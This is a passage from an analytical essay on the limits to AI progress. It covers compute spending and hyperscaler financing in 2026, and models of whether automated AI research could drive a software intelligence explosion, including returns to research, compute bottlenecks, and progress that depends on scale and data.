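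The essay estimates that each tenfold increase in compute spending adds about a year to the lead time, although it also mentions eight months and allows that four months is plausible. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times delay that to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so an extra year for each explains less than two years of the delay. The rest comes from letting delays accumulate from one increase to the next, which makes sense only if investors wait for each result before ordering more.

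AI companies mostly didn't wait for chips, electricity and finance to catch up in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. In January, analysts expected growth in AI capital spending to slow to 34 percent, according to Fortune (2026). But by July they had raised their forecast for the year from $485 billion to about $730 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported. Construction didn't slow down as sites grew, either. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

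However, this tests only part of the argument. The largest known site cost about $35 billion, so nobody has yet attempted the $300 billion step. Meta's Hyperion data centre, at over 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the company planned it. Lead times may well grow as predicted. The argument is weakest in assuming that companies would wait to see the returns before spending more, because fear of falling behind a competitor gives them a reason not to wait.

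### Growing by taking a larger share

A laboratory can also get more compute without new chips being made, by renting chips that other customers use now. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total was still less than half. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and other kinds of AI.

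This leaves room to grow for only a few years. If the two leaders have 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. OpenAI and Anthropic already account for over $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies have yet to fill, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

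Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. In 2025 that supply tripled while the big cloud companies' capital spending rose 70 percent. For supply to quadruple each year instead, spending would have to grow roughly 2.3-fold a year (1.7 × 4/3). If spending stayed flat, the laboratories' growth would slow, but compute would still grow for several years because companies would keep adding chips to those they already had.

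### Running out of GDP

World spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. This spending cannot exceed world output, and it would have to displace other investment or consumption well before reaching that limit. How soon that happens depends on how fast the spending grows. The table assumes spending of $1 trillion and world output of $120 trillion in 2026, with output growing 5 percent a year, including inflation.

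| Growth in AI spending | Share of world output in 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% a year | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 70% a year | 0.8% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 2.3-fold a year | 0.8% | 4.0% | 19% | 92% |

The first rate is Morgan Stanley's forecast for the big cloud companies in 2027, the second is the recent trend, and the third is the rate needed to quadruple the world's compute each year. Total world investment, including houses and railways, is roughly a quarter of world output. Spending that grows 2.3-fold a year would pass that level in 2031, while spending that grows 29 percent a year would take decades to reach it.

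Better AI could raise world output and so raise the limit, but output would have to grow 70 percent a year for spending to keep growing at that rate without taking a larger share. Some economists' models do support enormous investment. In the GATE model, the best amount to invest today is $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls that result dubious, mainly because a mistake on that scale would be so expensive.

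Reaching the limit wouldn't stop the loop, because chips keep improving. If spending settled at a fixed share of output, it would grow 5 percent a year under the assumptions above. With chips becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the amount of compute companies add could grow about 37 percent a year, far below today's 2.5-fold growth.

### Who pays before the revenue arrives

Finance could become a limit much sooner. At the end of October, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). These four and Oracle are the five largest *hyperscalers*, companies that run data centres on a huge scale.

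Epoch AI compared the five companies' capital spending with the cash their businesses generate. Spending was growing about 70 percent a year and cash 23 percent, so spending would catch up with cash around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued for two more years, each $100 of cash would grow to $151 and each $100 of spending to $289, and the companies would need outside money or their savings for almost half of their investment.

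Alphabet and Meta ran out of free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied. The trends pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of that year for Meta, but IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that both had already gone negative by the end of October 2026. The ratings agency S&P expects the five companies plus SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029, according to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). These companies are still profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life.

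Investors have filled the gap so far. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion in shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Their commitments to future spending stood at over $3 trillion in October, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Some leases run for 30 years and some of the purchases have nothing to do with AI, so the total is not a forecast of spending on compute. But the commitments make a sudden stop less likely, since breaking contracts is expensive.

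### Suppliers that finance their customers

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the building programme Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt. If the payments stop, lenders can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the loans, up to a limit. Google gives similar support for about $15 billion of data-centre debt.

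The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the main part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on the part it doesn't. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference saves $660 million a year in interest, though some of it exists because these lenders are repaid first. A high interest rate would normally restrain a young company with an uncertain future. A supplier's guarantee weakens that restraint by moving the risk onto the supplier.

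It also means that if demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose chip sales just as it had to cover the loans. Critics call such arrangements *circular financing*, especially when a supplier invests in a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. Nvidia has backed nearly one in three of the AI start-ups founded since 2023 that reached a value of $1 billion, according to PitchBook figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. Chip sales funded this way look like growing demand, even though no end customer has yet paid for the AI. Circular deals can therefore keep the compute loop going for a while when revenue alone would not, and a retreat by Nvidia would test how much of the growth depended on them.

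Epoch AI concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, wrote that capital, not compute, was becoming the main bottleneck. These three firms rent out computing power and have far weaker finances than Google or Broadcom. Both views can be right, because finance limits small borrowers long before it limits a laboratory with a rich guarantor.

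### The share falls of late 2026

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. US interest rates had risen in late summer, and the Nasdaq Composite index peaked on 6 October. The worst day was 5 November, after midterm elections that investors feared would slow data-centre building. The main index of chip shares fell as much as 11.2 percent that day, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value in a month, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

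Shares fell again on 4 December, when investors learned that Nvidia would probably delay a financial filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Oracle, which depends heavily on borrowing, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose over 4 percent to a record the same day. Investors were evidently still willing to buy some AI companies while selling others.

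There is little sign so far that companies have cut their plans. In October Meta raised the bottom of its forecast by $5 billion. But the combined forecast for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet was $15 billion to $20 billion lower than the sum of their August figures, and Microsoft seems to account for the difference. Its August figure was $190 billion, and the October total implies about $170 billion if Amazon and Alphabet left theirs unchanged. The drop could be a real cut, or it could come from mixing calendar years with Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June. Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of some data centres that Nebius, IREN and Nscale are building for it.

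But the October forecasts came before the worst of the falls, and the companies usually publish their next ones in late January. Current construction also uses money that investors committed a year or more ago. If more expensive financing is slowing the loop, the effect should appear first in smaller firms' new contracts, and should not affect the amount of working compute until 2027 or 2028.

### Signs that supply or finance is not binding

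The January forecasts will be a good test of whether finance is limiting growth. If the hyperscalers plan to increase spending by well over 29 percent in 2027 despite lower share prices and higher interest rates, lenders are not yet holding them back. The evidence would be stronger if laboratories could borrow without a supplier's guarantee at close to the rate they pay with one. If chip sales kept growing after Nvidia stopped investing in its customers, that would show that circular deals had mattered little.

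Judging physical supply requires looking at prices and quantities together. If chip rents and memory prices fell while the laboratories' use of compute kept growing threefold or fourfold a year, supply would be growing faster than demand. Falling rents with stagnant use would instead suggest a lack of customers. Build times for sites of several gigawatts will also be useful evidence. They should lengthen if the lead-time argument is right, but the sites finished by 2026 were too small to test this conclusively.

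If a company cuts its spending, its reasons will help show what is slowing growth. Scenarica suggests watching whether the company blames late deliveries of equipment such as transformers or a change in demand. Executives have an incentive to blame deliveries, so that explanation is worth checking against the equipment manufacturers' order books.

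## When does AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

Better software gets more work out of the chips a company already has, so it doesn't require new chip factories, power stations or data centres. If AI systems could write that software themselves, AI progress might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers call this a *software intelligence explosion*. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except its hardware, including its algorithms, training data and the tools people attach to it.

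In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In the passage Ord quotes, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

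Even if each machine can design a better successor, it may not do so faster than the last one did, so this argument doesn't show that progress speeds up. The better machine also has a harder job, because its predecessors have already made the easy improvements.

Eth and Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take three and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress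 accelerates only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for the growth of ideas in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

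growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. When λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When β is 0.5, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to 71 percent of what it was (2^−0.5), unless more researchers make up the difference.

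With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore fades. AI changes this because better software adds researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *C*, and *A* is the number of AI researchers that each chip can run. The workforce is then C × A, and putting this in place of *L* gives:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, written *r*, is called the *returns to research*, so progress accelerates when *r* is above one.

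Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. In the two cases below, the first doubling takes 100 days.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% as long as the last | 87 days | 54 days | 2.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% as long as the last | 123 days | 255 days | 4.6 years |

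Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient in either case, so an r of 0.8 still allows a lot of progress. The two paths also take some time to separate.

Because *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes AI researchers increasing in number but not in intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

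### Corn, computer chips and the wider economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It fell almost everywhere they looked. Research effort in the United States grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, but the economy's productivity grew more slowly at the end of that period than at the start, so research productivity fell 41-fold. By the time of the study, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

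These results don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because research productivity can fall steeply even when r is well above one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, or about five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort. Research productivity fell so far because the industry hired so many researchers. It hired them because demand for better chips was growing fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

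Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. Their equation leaves out duplicated effort (λ is one), so r is 1/β, which gives 5 for chips, 0.29 for the economy and 0.14 to 0.22 for corn. If AI did the research, progress would slow down in corn breeding but might not in chip design. The outcome for AI software depends on which of these cases it resembles.

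### Estimates for AI software

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson took estimates of how fast algorithms became more efficient in several fields and compared them with the growth in the number of researchers. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI. The table also includes converted figures from Bloom and colleagues for comparison.

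| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Corn yields | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| US economy | 0.29 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | 5 |

Image recognition has the best data of any AI field, and even there estimates of r range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its estimate because developers also improve models after the main stage of training, and because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. Each factor might double r, so Forethought's best guess became about 1 to 4. But the historical data all come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered the guess to about 0.5 to 2. The evidence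 therefore slightly favours acceleration but is inconclusive.

### How large and how fast?

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden simulate what would follow. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition, double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because researchers would no longer get more computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because they would no longer get larger machines to design algorithms for, and to 1.2 because the easier improvements will be gone by 2030.

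The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments first nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by more than two thirds, so the estimate of 1.2 depends more on judgement than on data.

In the simulation, AI takes over all the research at a laboratory, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher. Each system is as able as the person it replaces but thinks 30 times as fast. Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It then accelerates or slows depending on r, which falls towards zero as software approaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden place the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting level and call this a massive uncertainty.

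By one estimate, there is about a 60 percent chance that improvements in software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would fit in more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and the first version of ChatGPT.

Most of that speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. At the median settings, each doubling at first takes 97 percent as long as the one before, and this acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, because r has dropped to one by then. If the initial jump were much smaller, a return of 1.2 would do little to make up for it.

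For the same reason, an r below one does not rule out rapid change. In an example from Forethought's earlier report, r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

### Efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do

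Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that better AI simply means more AI researchers. If it did, enough mediocre researchers could replace any brilliant one. For example, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work each chip does on the tasks AI can already do, and includes doing those tasks better. Each has its own returns to research, and an explosion requires both to be above one.

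Suppose AI becomes enormously efficient but can do only half the tasks in research. People then concentrate on the other half, and research speeds up until their work limits its pace. Unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most 5.9-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on one task can substitute for progress on another, and at most twofold if it could not substitute at all. Research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the remaining human tasks.

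Suppose AI learns to do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. If the chips do as much work as 1,000 people and the lab also employs 1,000 people, its research output can never exceed that of 2,000 people. Since ideas also keep getting harder to find, growth fades.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at leading laboratories. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms. The estimated return is therefore 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

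Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli uses the time people needed for METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

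The return of 3.45 is uncertain, partly because the 60 percent figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. If Tadepalli had used every task longer than one hour, the return would be about 1.4. If instead one task could not make up for another at all, it would be about 1.3. With both changes it would be 0.5, and capability would prevent an explosion.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns were above one in 49 percent of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37 percent, only the capability return in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli says the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to give a precise one. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent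 of simulations, and this comparison does not depend on exactly where either return falls relative to one.

### The number that matters most

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

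Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements. Dividing each of them by the growth of staff shows how much they disagree.

| What became more efficient | Weight | Growth per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
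| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The measurement that carries the most weight is the only one of how much compute AI takes to run, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. However, it comes from a small group of open models over about a year and a half.

The lowest figure, 0.10, comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so training runs cannot keep growing in the same way. But 0.10 would be too low if researchers can still find innovations that improve efficiency at today's already very large scale.

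Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices, which would imply a return of about 3. The price decline is the wrong measure to use here because prices also fall when chips improve or sellers accept lower margins. Companies can also lower prices by using extra computing power to train a small model that is cheap to run, but this would be harder to keep doing with a fixed stock of chips.

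### Would automated research earn the same returns?

All these estimates come from human researchers whose computing power kept growing. If the extra computing power produced some of the progress, dividing progress by the growth in staff overstates the researchers' contribution. Tadepalli reports an alternative calculation that counts computing power for experiments as a research input. Inputs then grow by 1.15 a year on the logarithmic scale instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return drops from 1.07 to 0.80. This reasonable change in what counts as research effort changes the result from acceleration to a slowdown.

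Larger machines may also have given researchers new easy improvements to find, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. Forethought compared two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which comes closer to excluding the benefit of larger machines, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Because of this comparison, Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7.

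AI researchers could also do better than the historical record implies. Duplicated effort reduces the benefit of adding researchers who work at the same time, but AI systems can also think faster. Davidson and Houlden calculate that having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. If all efficiency gains went into faster thinking, λ would in effect be one. The case with a β of 0.75 would then have an r of 1.33 instead of 0.8, and progress would accelerate.

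AI might also become better than the best people at choosing which ideas to pursue. Tadepalli's model counts this only as greater efficiency on that one task, so it leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. Humans also still do some tasks at every stage of the model, so it is unsuitable for studying fully automated research.

There is also little reason to expect r to stay constant. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for some cancer treatments rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. AI software might also have easier periods, perhaps after a new method is discovered, and an estimate of r from one of those periods would be too high for the years after it. By the time AI can do all the research, weaker systems will already have helped to find many of the easier improvements.

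A laboratory could test much of this directly by giving AI researchers a fixed set of chips and recording how much work each successive doubling of efficiency takes. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, r is above one under the relevant conditions. The measurements would have to be precise, because each doubling takes about 1.9 times as much work as the one before if r is 1.07, and about 2.1 times as much if r is 0.93.

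## Can shortages of compute, people or time hold back automated research?

Even if returns to research are high, a million AI researchers might not supply much more research effort than a thousand. Researchers need computing power for experiments, time to wait for the results, and good judgement about what to try. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour could still run short of any of these.

### The experiment bottleneck

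Researchers can rarely tell by thought alone whether a new training method works. They have to train a model with it, which takes chips. To describe output that depends on two inputs like these, economists often use a *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers, and α (alpha) is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the two inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how fast research can go.

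Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the case of equal weights (α = 0.5), with compute held at its present level (K = 1). When ρ is −0.2, the formula becomes:

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With today's labour (L = 1), the speed is one. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks to 0.40 with 100 times the labour and 0.06 with a million times, which gives speeds of 6 and 24. With unlimited labour the term falls to zero, leaving 0.5^(−5), or 32, so however many AI researchers the laboratory adds, its software can't improve more than 32 times as fast as it does now.

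That ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table also gives the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
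|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI took −0.4 from a study of American factories and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Research would approach its top speed, and then progress would slow because ideas keep getting harder to find.

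Even in the borderline case where ρ is exactly zero, if the weights are equal, only half of the research input grows as software improves, so the returns to research must exceed two, instead of one, for progress to accelerate.

### What the laboratories' spending suggests

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from AI companies' choices. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying far more compute per employee is treating compute and labor as substitutes.

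Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, so compute would not hold back automated research. But Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments that a company's research compute could support, meaning training runs as large as its biggest ones. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

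The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and a company buys four times as much compute per researcher. The ratio of compute to labour has quadrupled in response to a halved price, which gives an elasticity of two. Now suppose the company's largest training run has also grown fourfold. A near-frontier experiment uses four times the compute at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. Each researcher still gets the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

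The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, because it dropped to 0.89 when they priced compute differently, just across the line from substitutes to complements. The remaining question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

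### Can AI researchers get round the shortage of chips?

Forethought expects compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than factory data imply. Factory studies typically cover cases where labour per machine varied about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would make progress six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best employee.

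Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies short of one input eventually redesign production to use less of it. People might need years to reorganise a laboratory around abundant labour, but Forethought thinks fast AI systems could do it in days or weeks.

Forethought also considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible, because AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. It therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed, informed by conversations with AI researchers. Forethought says that accepting a low ceiling is a viable position for a sceptic.

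A stronger reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to the formula double, so research effort doubles and has no ceiling. Progress then accelerates if the returns to research are above one, just as it would without the bottleneck.

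This reply works only if experiments on models of a fixed capability remain useful. If researchers must test ideas on models near the size of the latest one, better software doesn't let them run more tests, because they use the same efficiency gains to make the latest model more capable. Forethought answers that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. That is good evidence that near-frontier experiments aren't all that matters, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew throughout the decade.

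History also counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck, in which raw compute and labour are strong complements. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by many more powers of ten than the number of researchers. If the simplest version were right, people would have become the scarce input long ago, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Instead, they kept buying chips in enormous quantities. But the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher has changed far less, so this argument does not rule out the near-frontier version either.

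Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. It expects any compute bottleneck to matter mainly in the later stages. However, with 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a speed of 10 when ρ is −0.2 and 32 when ρ is zero. A threefold difference at that stage is large enough to change a forecast for the first year.

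AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, and they compete with experiments for those chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently thought this labour was more valuable than other uses of the chips. But the share may have started very small, and as it grows, each further increase takes chips from more valuable experiments.

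### Improvements that depend on scale

A fixed stock of chips could also make each discovery less useful. By one estimate, language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by retraining small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, those innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient. When they included other researchers' estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

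The researchers found much of the missing progress when they varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 suggests that the switch to an early form of the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by a further 2.6.

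These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew each year partly because companies kept training larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, that advantage would stop growing. Researchers might also struggle to find new improvements, because an idea that helps greatly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. This makes it less likely that AI researchers could manage with small experiments alone.

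The results for 2023 are extrapolated a long way from the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which has driven much of the progress since. Still, scale dependence is one of the more serious threats to a software explosion. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example that algorithms might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve the returns to research and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

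Davidson and Houlden's simulation already includes a cut of nearly that size, from 3 to 1.7, to account for the loss of larger machines. If only the 12 percent of progress that doesn't depend on scale continued, the cut would be from 3 to 0.36.

### Progress that comes from better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for newer designs. Beren (2025) had argued something similar in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but saw signs that new designs and training methods were beginning to contribute more.

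Larger models may benefit less from carefully chosen text because they have room to learn from nearly everything. Many of the newer designs also let developers train much larger models without training breaking down, a benefit that does not appear in experiments on small models. The figures of 12 and 3.7 are therefore a poor guide to the leading laboratories.

If better data is the main source of progress, that source could run out. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same scrape of the internet, and developers can improve a fixed stock only so much by filtering it. Companies now pay experts to write demonstrations, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any person can. But automated researchers might be very good at improving data, since they can try a new filter, train a model and see whether the filter helped.

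Forethought expects the lack of human examples to slow a software explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating. Forethought argues that every step becomes harder by about the same proportion. If each step takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, each step can still be shorter than the one before.

That conclusion holds only if the data problem stays nearly constant in severity. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, each doubling of efficiency at first takes 97 percent as long as the one before. If the data problem became 4 percent worse with every doubling, each doubling would take about 101 percent as long as the one before (0.97 × 1.04), and progress would slow down.

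### How many researchers can work at once?

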